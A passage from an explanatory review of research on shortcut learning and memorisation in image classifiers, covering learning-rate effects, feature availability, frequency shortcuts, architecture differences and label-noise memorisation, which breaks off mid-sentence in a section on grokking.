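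Small steps correct the overrepresented feature twice as fast. If training stops at a small loss ε, nearly all the remaining error is in the other feature, and the test loss is about 1.5ε. Large steps keep overshooting on the overrepresented feature while the other feature settles. Lowering the learning rate then corrects the overrepresented feature too, and at the same training loss ε the test loss is about 0.75ε. The large learning rate therefore reverses the order in which the features are learned, without any noise. This order affects the result only because training stops early; with enough training, both routes would reach the same point. Nakkiran regards this account as compatible with Li and colleagues' and suggests that both effects may occur in real networks. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) also finds that large steps help with plain gradient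 descent on a convex problem.

It also matters how large the learning rate is. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained networks at many fixed rates and then continued training at a small one. The best starting rates were in a narrow range just above the highest rate at which training converges. Well above that range, the networks became worse at extracting useful features, although gradually lowering the rate could reverse much of this decline.

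Their results also cast doubt on the idea that large learning rates generally favour patterns that are easy to fit. They filtered CIFAR-10 test images to leave only coarse, medium or fine detail. Networks that had started training at rates in the best range did much better on medium detail than on the rest. Networks with small rates did about equally well on all three, with a slight preference for background colour and coarse shapes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that a large rate may favour more complex features if they predict the label better. They compared networks after long training at each rate, so the result is about which features a network ends up using, not the order in which it learns them. They also warn that spurious features could complicate their conclusion.

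### A large learning rate can help even if the shortcut comes first

A network can learn a spurious feature first and still learn the class feature later. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe how a large learning rate can cause this without added Gaussian noise. In their model of the data, every image contains a weak feature, such as the shape of an object, and most also contain a strong feature with larger numerical values, such as a background. With a small learning rate, the network fits the strong feature, its error on most images falls to nearly zero, and it barely learns the weak feature.

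With a large learning rate, the network keeps overshooting. Its output on images with the strong feature is too low after one step and too high after the next, and these errors don't cancel. Suppose the weight on the strong feature rises by 50% and then falls by a third, which returns it to its starting value. The weak feature is five times smaller, and in this model its weight changes by 1/25 of those percentages, so it rises by 2% and then falls by 1.33%, ending 0.64% larger. After about 109 such cycles, the weak feature's weight has doubled, while the strong feature's weight is back at its starting value.

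In a small test of the theory, Lu and colleagues trained networks on 16 artificial examples, two of which lacked the strong feature, and tested them on 32 new examples, four of which lacked it. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 99.38% with the large learning rate and 93.75% with the small one. The lower figure amounts to two mistakes in 32, as expected from guessing on the four examples without the strong feature. The network with the small learning rate had memorised the two training examples that lacked the strong feature, fitting them mainly by their noise. The proof assumes that the oscillation continues and that the strong feature is at least 100 times larger than the weak one, but in the test it was five times larger.

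Here the network learns the strong feature first at either learning rate. The large rate matters because it keeps the network learning after it can classify most examples correctly using the strong feature.

### Tests on other shortcuts

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested the effect of the learning rate on a much wider range of data. Some of their datasets were artificial, such as strings of bits and the stars and moons of Geirhos and colleagues. Others combined or altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and two consisted of photographs of faces and birds. In most experiments they kept the learning rate constant until the network labelled every training image correctly, and they averaged their results over at least three runs.

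Unlike Li and colleagues' patch, the spurious features in these datasets sometimes contradict the label. In Colored MNIST, each digit has a typical colour, but 2.5% of the training images have another digit's colour. The share is also 2.5% in Double MNIST, and 10% in most of the other experiments. In the test sets made from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the spurious feature is independent of the label. With ten classes, it matches the label about one time in ten, so a network that used only this feature would score about 10%.

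The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates the researchers tried. For CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the accuracies are for whichever combination of gender and hair colour the network classified least accurately.

| Dataset | Class feature | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Colour | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
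| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image distortion | ResNet18 | 35.2% | 47.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Digit beside it | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object | Digit beside it | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA | Gender | Hair colour | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable, but the size of the effect varied greatly. On Double MNIST, a good choice of rate almost removed the problem. On MNIST-CIFAR, it made no real difference to a fully connected network, and even the best ResNet18 mislabelled more than half the test images. Accuracy on the worst-off group in CelebA stayed below 50%, the level expected from random guessing between two classes.

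Other settings besides the learning rate have this effect. On Colored MNIST with ResNet18, accuracy ranged from 68.4% to 90.3% when only the batch size changed, and from 68.4% to 91.2% when only the momentum changed, which carries part of each step over into the next. With a penalty on large parameters, accuracy reached 89.7%. Other settings can therefore match the accuracy of large learning rates, but Barsbey and colleagues recommend large learning rates because they also make networks easier to compress.

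They attribute the gain in accuracy to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature, so it is right on most images and wrong on the conflicting ones. A large learning rate quickly increases the size of the network's scores, which makes it more confident. Cross-entropy is very small for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one, so the few conflicting images soon dominate the loss.

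A two-class example with invented scores shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a network classifies by a spurious feature that agrees with the label in 975 of 1,000 training images and conflicts with it in 25. If the network scores the class it picks 2 points above the other, each correctly classified image has a loss of 0.127 and each conflicting image has a loss of 2.127, so the 25 conflicting images make up 30% of the total loss. If the difference grows to 10 points, the losses are 0.00005 and 10. The 25 images then make up 99.98% of the total, and training consists almost entirely of correcting them. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that, with two classes, multiplying every score by k makes the ratio of the loss on conflicting images to the loss on the others grow like k·e^(αk), where α is positive and depends on the network's margin on the correctly classified images.

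The theorem assumes a network that already follows the spurious feature and has large scores. It does not prove that a large learning rate leads such a network to the class feature, since the network could instead correct its errors on the conflicting images by memorising them, as the researchers suggest it does at small rates. Their evidence for the rest of the explanation is experimental. Across learning rates, test accuracy rose closely with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting images during training. In one network, they saw a hidden unit depend increasingly on the spurious feature until a single large update reset it. They describe their account as far from complete.

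They also tracked the order of learning directly by estimating how much each pixel contributed to the network's predictions at different points in training. On Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks relied mainly on spurious features early on at both a small learning rate (0.001) and a large one (0.1), but only the large-rate networks later relied on them less. This shift can begin very early. Starting a CIFAR-10 network at 0.1 and dropping the rate to 0.001 after 1,000 steps, or two epochs with batches of 100 images, gave nearly the whole benefit of the higher rate.

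In these experiments, a large learning rate made the network stop relying on a shortcut it had learned first, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiment it delayed learning of the patch. Two differences in the data may explain this. First, a digit's colour is easy to learn even with noisy updates, while the patch depends on a faint pattern that noisy updates can prevent the network from learning. Second, Colored MNIST contains images whose colour points to the wrong class, so relying on colour is penalised. No patch in Li and colleagues' training set pointed to the wrong class, so using the patch was not penalised, and the large-rate network learned it too once the rate fell at epoch 30.

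## Which kinds of pattern are learned first, and which are ignored?

Whether a network uses a spurious pattern depends on the learning rate, and also on how hard the pattern is compared with the class feature, how reliably it predicts the label, how many images contain it and what it looks like. Researchers have varied these properties in controlled experiments, but most tested only finished networks, so they did not measure the order of learning. One exception is *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), in which Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues studied coarse and fine image detail and recorded what their networks learned in the first few hundred steps.

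### When the spurious image is harder than the object

Murali and colleagues used their stacked pictures to vary the relative difficulty of the class feature and the spurious one. Each picture is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. The lower half holds the class feature, and the upper half holds a spurious image that always matches the label in training. In one version, the lower half shows a coat or a dress, and the upper half shows an airplane with one garment and an automobile with the other.

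The researchers ranked the datasets' difficulty by average prediction depth, which is low when a network reaches its answers in early layers. It was 2.2 for MNIST digits, 3.9 for Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), 5.0 for Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and 6.8 for CIFAR-10. A second measure, based on how uncertain a group of linear classifiers was about each image, gave the same order. The researchers then trained a ResNet18 four times on each combination and blanked out the upper half to measure clean accuracy.

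| Spurious image (depth) | Class image (depth) | Easier half | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | Class | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | Spurious | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | Class | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | Spurious | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | Class | 99.50 ± 0.66% |
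| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | Spurious | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

The first two rows use the same coats and dresses. A network trained with airplanes and automobiles above the clothes could classify the clothes almost perfectly on their own, while one trained with digits above them did no better than guessing. Every spurious image predicted the training label perfectly, so the strength of the correlation cannot explain the difference. But a network that ended up ignoring the airplanes may still have used them earlier in training.

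The last row doesn't fit the pattern. A white 5-by-5-pixel patch marks one of the two Japanese characters. The patch is easier than the digits, yet clean accuracy averaged 69% and varied widely between runs. Murali and colleagues think the two features were so close in difficulty that the random starting parameters determined which one the network used.

The average and spread don't show whether each network relied on a single feature. One run at 99% and three at about 59% would produce roughly these figures, but so would four runs spaced evenly from 46% to 92%, in which case most of the networks would have used a mixture of both features. The patch and the digits are also 1.1 layers apart in difficulty, which is not much less than the 1.7 layers between the digits and the clothes in the second row, where the network relied almost completely on the digits. Either reliance changes sharply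 over a small range of difficulty, or average depth doesn't capture something about the patch.

### Reliable features and available features

In most data, one feature predicts the label more reliably than another, and the more reliable one may be harder to learn. A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. *What shapes feature representations?* estimates availability before training by testing how well a linear probe can read a feature from a network with random parameters.

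The study used images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures. In two types of untrained convolutional network, probes decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were shape and colour, probes decoded colour almost perfectly after training, but in some layers they decoded shape less well than before. When the features were shape and texture, probes decoded shape better than texture. In both cases, the feature that was easier to decode before training remained easier to decode afterwards, and training partly suppressed the other feature, even though it predicted the label equally well.

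This ranking does not hold for all images. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape, the reverse of what happened here. Availability therefore has to be measured separately for each set of images.

To test availability against predictivity, the researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. Half of each string carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs can detect. The other half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which a weighted sum cannot compute. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of the strings, and the researchers varied the easy feature's agreement from 50% to 100%.

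When the easy feature was little better than chance, the network relied on the hard one. But at 80% agreement, it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was right more often.

Relying on the easy feature lowers accuracy even on new strings from the same source. A network that followed the easy feature would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for one that followed the hard feature. Someone using an ordinary test set would notice the loss only if they knew that 90% was possible. The point at which the network switches probably also depends on the amount of data, since a complicated rule is hard to learn from 256 strings.

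In one case in the image experiments, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second agreed with the first only some of the time. The perfect feature always became easier for probes to read. The second usually stayed the same or became harder to read, and it became slightly easier only when the two agreed 90% of the time. An imperfect feature may therefore have less influence when a perfect one is available, although a probe's ability to read a feature does not prove that the classifier uses it.

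### How many images must carry the pattern?

A feature can have low predictivity because it often indicates the wrong class, or because it is absent from most images even though it always indicates the right class when present. For example, a patch that appears on one dog in five and on nothing else always indicates a dog when it is present.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, varied how often such a patch appeared. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 pictures of dogs, ships and automobiles. Only dog pictures had the patch, a coloured square in the lower right corner, and the share of dogs with it ranged from 0% to 100% across 17 networks. They tested each network on dogs without the patch, to measure clean accuracy for that class, and on ships with the patch, as a conflict test.

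As the share of training dogs with the patch rose, accuracy fell on both tests, but it fell much sooner on the patched ships, which the networks began to label as dogs. They still recognised most dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs carried it.

The two tests give different results because of the training data. Every patched training picture shows a dog, even when few dogs carry the patch, so training never penalises the network for classifying a patched picture as a dog. The network fails to recognise dogs without the patch only when it also has too few of them to learn from. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of dogs, so when 95% carry the patch, about 250 do not, and the network has to classify these by the animal. At 100%, none remain, and the network can learn that a picture without the patch never shows a dog.

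A developer who tested only on unpatched pictures would therefore underestimate how much the patch affects the network. Common tools for explaining predictions can also miss the problem. Bacha and George put a red square on training pictures of sheep but not of cows, and the network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, mainly highlighted the sheep, and it could not highlight the cause of the error because the square was missing from the picture.

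The researchers found the cause by examining the training images instead. For each training image, they compared the parameter changes it would produce with those the misclassified picture would produce, then identified the pixels that most affected the comparison. In the dog experiment, more of these pixels fell inside the patch as the patch's share increased. They checked only five patched ships at each share, but the result agrees with the accuracy tests.

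### Small marks and faint masks

A pattern can also be reliable and fairly rare but spread across the whole image. Dagaev and colleagues compared a pattern like this with a small, visible mark. The mark was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The diffuse pattern was a fixed mask of random noise for each class, added to the whole image and barely visible to people. Each pattern appeared on a random 30% of the training images in its class.

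The researchers trained networks on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, ten times per pair. With either pattern, networks trained the ordinary way had very high accuracy when the pattern matched the object's class and low accuracy when it matched the other class. A shortcut can therefore override the object even when people cannot see it or when it does not appear in most images.

The two patterns look very different, but both are easy to fit. Dagaev and colleagues showed this with a deliberately weak network, which had one small convolutional layer and one classification layer. With no non-linear step between the layers, it could only compute weighted sums of the pixels. The noise mask is faint at each pixel, but a weighted sum can add up its effect across all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The network learned to confidently label most images that contained either pattern, and its predictions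 were much less confident for images without one.

This difference in confidence made it possible to reduce the larger network's reliance on the shortcut. For each training image, the researchers computed a weight:

weight = 1 − (probability the weak network gives the correct label).

An image that the weak network labels correctly with 98% confidence gets a weight of 0.02, while one at 55% gets 0.45. Multiplying each image's loss by its weight makes the larger network learn mostly from images that are difficult for the weak one. After this training, the larger network did about equally well on images with a matching pattern, a conflicting pattern or no pattern. The network could therefore learn the class features from this data, even though ordinary training left it dependent on the shortcut.

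The weights have to come from a weak network. Using these weights, a simple classifier could tell images with a shortcut from the rest about 91% of the time. When the weights came from a network as large as the target, it was right 70% of the time, no better than assuming that no image has a shortcut. The method also helped less on pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, perhaps because the weak network could learn some of their class features and so reduced the weight of useful images.

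Dagaev and colleagues tested the networks after training, so they did not measure when the larger network learned either pattern. They assume that a weak network can learn a shortcut, which is different from assuming that a strong network learns it early. Their method would probably miss Li and colleagues' patch, which a linear classifier cannot use reliably.

### Coarse and fine detail

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad and capture gradual changes in brightness, such as a blue sky fading towards the horizon, while high-frequency waves are narrow and capture fine detail, such as fur or the edges of letters. Earlier work found that networks trained for regression, which means predicting continuous values, learn low frequencies first. If classifiers did the same, they would learn coarse features before fine ones, whether or not those features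 were spurious.

Wang and colleagues tested this with artificial 32-by-32-pixel images. They divided the frequencies into four bands, from lowest to highest, and made four datasets. Each dataset had one special band, which they used differently in each of the four classes.

| Class | Frequencies in its images | When ResNet18 learned it |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | The special band only | First |
| C0 | The other three bands, plus a fixed set of frequencies found in no other class | Second |
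| C1 | The other three bands | Later |
| C2 | All four bands | Later |

The researchers measured each class's F1 score over the first 500 training steps. This score is high only if the network finds most images of the class and seldom applies the label to others. Class C3 scored highest at first in all four datasets, even when its images contained only the highest frequencies. The network therefore started with the class whose frequencies set it apart most clearly, which did not always mean starting with coarse detail.

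This experiment gives direct evidence about the order in which the network learns classes. The special band defines C3 in both the training and test images, so it is a class feature, not a spurious one. The experiment shows that the network can learn a distinctive class feature first even if that feature consists of fine detail. It does not compare a shortcut with a class feature in the same image.

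To look for the same effect in photographs, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes. For each class c and frequency (u, v), they counted how many other classes had less of that frequency on average, and subtracted the number that had more:

D_c(u, v) = Σ sign(E_c(u, v) − E_k(u, v)), summed over the other classes k.

Here E is the average strength of the frequency in a class. With ten classes, the result ranges from −9, if every other class has more of the frequency, to +9, if every other class has less. Zebra pictures had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, while hummingbird pictures were weak at almost every frequency.

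Over the first 1,200 steps, Wang and colleagues tested the network on images that kept only the lower or only the higher frequencies. Precision, the share of pictures given a label that belong to that class, was generally higher for zebras than for other classes. Recall, the share of a class's pictures that the network labels correctly, was generally higher for hummingbirds. They conclude that the network learned these two classes faster than the rest.

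The photographs give weaker evidence than the artificial images. A network can have high precision on zebras because it rarely predicts that label, and high recall on hummingbirds because it predicts that label too often. Filtering may also bias predictions towards hummingbirds, since removing frequencies weakens any picture and so makes it more like a typical hummingbird picture.

Wang and colleagues also looked for what they call frequency shortcuts in fully trained networks. They removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss rose, and kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class. When pictures contained only the top 5% for zebras, a ResNet18 still recognised 80% of zebras, compared with 96% from complete pictures. It also labelled 12% of filtered pictures without zebras as zebras, compared with 0.2% of unfiltered ones. It labelled a picture of a person in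 zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.84% confidence.

It is debatable whether relying on stripes to recognise zebras is a shortcut in the usual sense. Stripes are part of the animal and still identify it when the background changes, so they are a class feature, although a network that relies only on them will make mistakes. One of the tests used to show the harm is also questionable. It used images of horses and counted "zebra" as the correct answer because the two animals have similar shapes. The ResNet18 labelled 2.9% of the horses as zebras. A network that had learned both the shape and the stripes of zebras might also score low on this test, because horses have no stripes.

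*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) later revised some of these results by testing groups of frequencies together, because a texture or shape usually consists of several. The new search started with large blocks of frequencies, kept the groups that gave the lowest loss for a class, and looked within those for smaller groups. It showed that the older method had missed strong frequency patterns in several classes. For pictures of oxen, the older method had found a set of frequencies from which the network recognised only 2%, while the new search found a set of similar size from which the network recognised 90%.

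The new search was also fast enough to run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Both convolutional networks and transformers could recognise some classes from a small set of frequencies. The networks did better on these classes than on others when the test pictures were ordinary or had noise, blur or similar damage. They did worse on these classes than on others when the pictures were cartoons, paintings or other artistic versions, which change or remove the original textures.

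A network may be able to get the right answer from a set of frequencies alone and still use other features. Among the four networks tested, a compact transformer called CCT had the most classes for which a set of frequencies was enough. It also scored about 58% on the damaged pictures, compared with 49% for a ResNet50 that was equally accurate on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT had learned other features as well. The study examined networks after training, so it does not show whether they learned the frequency patterns before those other features.

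### The type of network

Some types of network can use patterns that others cannot. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) compared three types on four datasets in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*. They put a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in a different place for each class, then measured the gap in accuracy between test images with and without the patch. A larger gap means the network relies more on the patch.

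Convolutional networks had the smallest gap, fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons) had a larger one, and vision transformers with positional encodings had the largest. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Positional encodings are numbers added to each patch to mark where it came from. Without them, the transformer has little information about where each patch was, and its results were close to those of the convolutional networks.

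The paper's abstract differs from its results, describing transformers without positional encodings as the models that ignore the image most. The results are more plausible, because only the position of the patch distinguishes the classes. The ranking may not hold for other shortcuts, since a transformer without positional encodings could still use a patch whose colour indicated the class.

Other experiments also suggest that no type of network is always the most resistant to shortcuts. In Barsbey and colleagues' test with a digit beside each CIFAR-10 object, a ResNet18 was more accurate than a fully connected network at the best learning rate and less accurate at the worst. Dagaev and colleagues compared two convolutional networks, a ResNet and a VGG, and found the ResNet more susceptible to their patterns. They suggest that its skip connections, which pass information directly to later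 layers, may help simple features reach the output.

A more powerful network does not necessarily rely less on shortcuts. When Dagaev and colleagues trained models on digits whose colours correlated with the label, a linear classifier scored 62% on ordinary digits and a 56-layer ResNet scored 38%. The ResNet could learn to recognise digits by shape, since it reached 99.6% when trained on ordinary ones, but fitting the coloured digits required little use of shape.

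Suhail and colleagues also found that a large learning rate increased the gap, and they argue that fast training favours whatever is easiest to learn. Li and colleagues and Barsbey and colleagues saw the opposite effect. Neither group's explanation seems to apply to this patch, which is plain white and never indicates the wrong class in training. That could be why a large rate did not help, but it does not explain why the gap widened. Suhail and colleagues' rates may also have been far above the range that Sadrtdinov and colleagues found best.

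## Are single training examples memorised before or after general patterns?

In most experiments on images, networks begin to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise single ones. Patches, noise masks and zebra stripes are shared patterns of this kind. The main evidence for this order comes from deliberately mislabelled images, because a network can fit a random wrong label only by memorising that example.

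### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one and trained standard networks without changing any settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, matched the random labels on 100% of the training images. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing, compared with 85.75% after training on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception matched 95.20% of about a million random labels. Training took only a small factor longer than with true labels.

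These networks therefore have enough capacity to memorise a whole training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the set of functions they can learn is not simple, even though they generalise well on natural data. The experiment does not show whether networks memorise when the labels are true, or at what point in training they would.

Shared features seem to hinder memorisation. The networks began to fit images of pure random noise sooner than they began to fit photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. It is harder to learn different labels for two photographs of cats if they look alike.

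### Real images and wrong labels

Arpit and colleagues tested whether networks fit real data in the same way as noise. They trained a fully connected network for one epoch, repeated this 100 times with different starting parameters and image orders, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If the network simply stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard. For example, if the network had a 50% chance of classifying each example correctly, about 95% of the examples would each be classified correctly in 40 to 60 of the 100 runs.

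For images of random noise, accuracy varied from example to example about as much as chance would predict. For real images it varied far more, with many examples classified correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. The network had apparently learned simple patterns within one epoch that made some examples easy. For real images with random labels, accuracy varied less than with correct labels but more than chance would predict, so the network made some use of shared patterns even there.

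Arpit and colleagues randomised the labels of 20% to 80% of the training images. Accuracy on correctly labelled validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels without much reducing accuracy on real data.

The peak is indirect evidence, because it doesn't show how the network classified the mislabelled images before it memorised them. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured this on MNIST in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They replaced some labels with random wrong ones and trained a network with two hidden layers ten times at each noise level.

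| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images given their true label at epoch 5 | Epoch when half had their wrong label | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks predicted the wrong training label for at most 3% of the mislabelled images. The share reached 10% only around epochs 10 to 12. Test accuracy was highest between epochs 3 and 6, before most of the memorising happened.

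The networks could learn the digits even when 80% of the labels were wrong, because the errors were spread over nine other classes and the true label was still the most common one. Among images of a 3, for example, 20% had the label "3" and about 9% had each wrong label.

When every label was wrong, the only pattern left was that a digit never had its correct label. The networks learned this too. From the first epoch onwards, test accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing, and it ended at 0.5%. Memorisation began later, between about epochs 10 and 15 depending on the measure.

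Many methods for training on badly labelled data rely on networks learning general patterns before they memorise single examples. These methods treat an image with a consistently small loss as probably correctly labelled (*ChronoSelect*, 2025).

### Why wrong labels have little effect at first

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) reports that deeper networks also learn general patterns before they memorise single examples. The networks tested included a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 with half its labels randomised. Before the VGG-16 fitted the random labels, it gave many of the mislabelled images their true label.

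They explain this by looking at the gradient in the last layer. Let φ(x) be the activation of one unit in the layer before it, and φ̄ the unit's average activation over all the training images. For the weight that connects this unit to the class "cat", the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

−average over all images of [P(cat | x) · (φ(x) − φ̄)],

where P(cat | x) is 1 if the training label is "cat" and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction to the gradient. The weight therefore rises if images labelled "cat" activate the unit more than average.

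Suppose 250 correctly labelled cats each activate the unit 1 point above average. Their contributions add up to 250. Another 250 images were labelled "cat" at random, and each is equally likely to activate the unit 1 point above or below average. Their contributions mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 16, the square root of 250. Each mislabelled image affects the weight as much as a correctly labelled one, but the mislabelled images push it in different directions.

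The rest of the gradient depends on the network's predictions. At the start of training, the network gives every class about the same probability, so this part is small for all images. The argument applies only near the start. Stephenson and colleagues worked it out for gradient descent on the whole training set, not on small batches.

Wrong labels affect the gradient much more later in training. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. Between epochs 15 and 20, the mislabelled images contributed about as much to the gradient as all the correctly labelled ones together. This makes sense because an image produces almost no gradient once the network fits it confidently.

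The two groups also pulled in largely opposite directions. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite directions, was below −0.75 for most of the time the network was memorising the wrong labels. Fitting the wrong labels therefore worked against fitting the correct ones, which may help explain why test accuracy often falls at this stage.

### Keeping only the updates that examples agree on

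If memorisation depends on updates that few examples share, blocking those updates should prevent it without preventing the network from learning general patterns. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, tested this with a method they call the AND-mask. For each parameter, the method checks whether the examples in a batch would move it up or down. It keeps the update only if

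|number of examples for "up" − number for "down"| ≥ τ × batch size.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used batches of 80 images, so a threshold τ of 0.2, for example, would require at least 48 of them to give the same direction. With τ = 0, the method is ordinary training.

An ordinarily trained ResNet memorised CIFAR-10 with random labels, but raising the mask's threshold slightly prevented this. With the true labels, the network learned and generalised with or without the mask. The researchers then randomised 25% of the labels. Under ordinary training, the network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the mask, test accuracy rose slowly but steadily, and the network predicted the wrong labels less often than chance because it gave those images their true labels.

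This is stronger evidence than a correlation between gradients and learning order, because the researchers changed the updates and memorisation stopped. But agreement between images doesn't distinguish class features from shortcuts. A patch that occurs in thousands of images also produces updates that agree across many examples, so the mask would probably let the network learn it. The mask stopped a network from using shortcuts in an artificial dataset, but each of those shortcuts worked in only one group of examples, and the mask compared updates between groups.

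### Undoing memorisation by rewinding a layer

A network can memorise wrong labels and still keep the general patterns it learned earlier. Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16 for 1,000 epochs, until it had memorised the random labels in its training data. Its early layers still grouped the mislabelled images by their true class, and only the late layers grouped them by their training label.

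The researchers then reset only the last convolutional layer to its parameters from an earlier epoch. The resulting network had more than 90% of the accuracy of the best earlier version. They concluded that memorisation happens mostly in the later layers.

Maini and colleagues disagree. In two ResNets and a vision transformer, resetting the final layers to their values from earlier epochs had little effect on how well the networks reproduced the wrong labels. They also reset one layer of a ResNet at a time to its starting values and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce those labels.

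One group of researchers argues that memorisation depends on a small number of units scattered across the layers. To test whether they could control where it happens, they reserved some units for particular training examples. When they switched these units off after training, the network gave mislabelled CIFAR-10 images their wrong labels 3% of the time, down from 99%, while accuracy on correctly labelled images changed only slightly.

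Feldman and Zhang's attempt to retrain only the last layer supports the same conclusion. Maini and colleagues' results show that the late layers do not matter most in networks in general, though they may in VGG-16.

### General learning can continue during memorisation

Networks may learn some general patterns first but start to memorise before they have learned all of them. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 automobiles. They kept the true labels for the cats and dogs, and randomly labelled each automobile "cat" or "dog".

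In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new images of cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorised the randomly labelled automobiles. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and their accuracy fell little afterwards. The result was similar when the researchers randomised the labels of some cats and dogs instead, although accuracy fell visibly in some networks.

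Accuracy therefore does not always fall as it did for Arpit and colleagues. But depth alone does not prevent the fall, since Stephenson and colleagues' deep networks lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 with half the labels randomised. That task has 100 classes and a larger share of random labels than Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's task, which was only to tell cats from dogs.

### An apparent exception on MNIST

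Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report that networks can fit wrong labels before correct ones if each update uses the whole training set. On MNIST with 5% wrong labels, their network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first update. After the second, it matched 6.47% of the wrong labels and 46.29% of the correct ones.

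These numbers do not show memorisation. If the network predicts the true label for 2.86% of images, it predicts one of the nine wrong digits for the other 97.14%. A randomly assigned wrong label would then match its prediction in about 97.14/9 = 10.8% of cases, even if the network had memorised nothing. The same calculation gives 6.0% for the second epoch, close to the observed 6.47%. This assumes that the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits, as they were over the other possible answers in Liu and Lu's main experiments.

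Those experiments used arithmetic instead of images. A two-layer network learned to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113. Here, too, the network fitted wrong answers sooner than correct ones. But it reached 100% training accuracy long before it did well on new sums, so it also memorised many of the correct answers before it learned the general rule.

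### Grokking and double descent

A long delay between fitting the training set and generalising is called grokking. In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again, either during training or as networks get larger. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that both result from three types of pattern:

- fast patterns that generalise well, such as simple rules of thumb
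- medium-speed patterns that generalise poorly, such as memorised examples
- slow patterns that generalise well

In their model, the probability that pattern i correctly classifies a training example at time t is

pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))).

This is an S-shaped curve. The number γᵢ is the share of examples the pattern can eventually classify, αᵢ is how steeply the curve rises, and bᵢ is when it reaches half its final height. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does:

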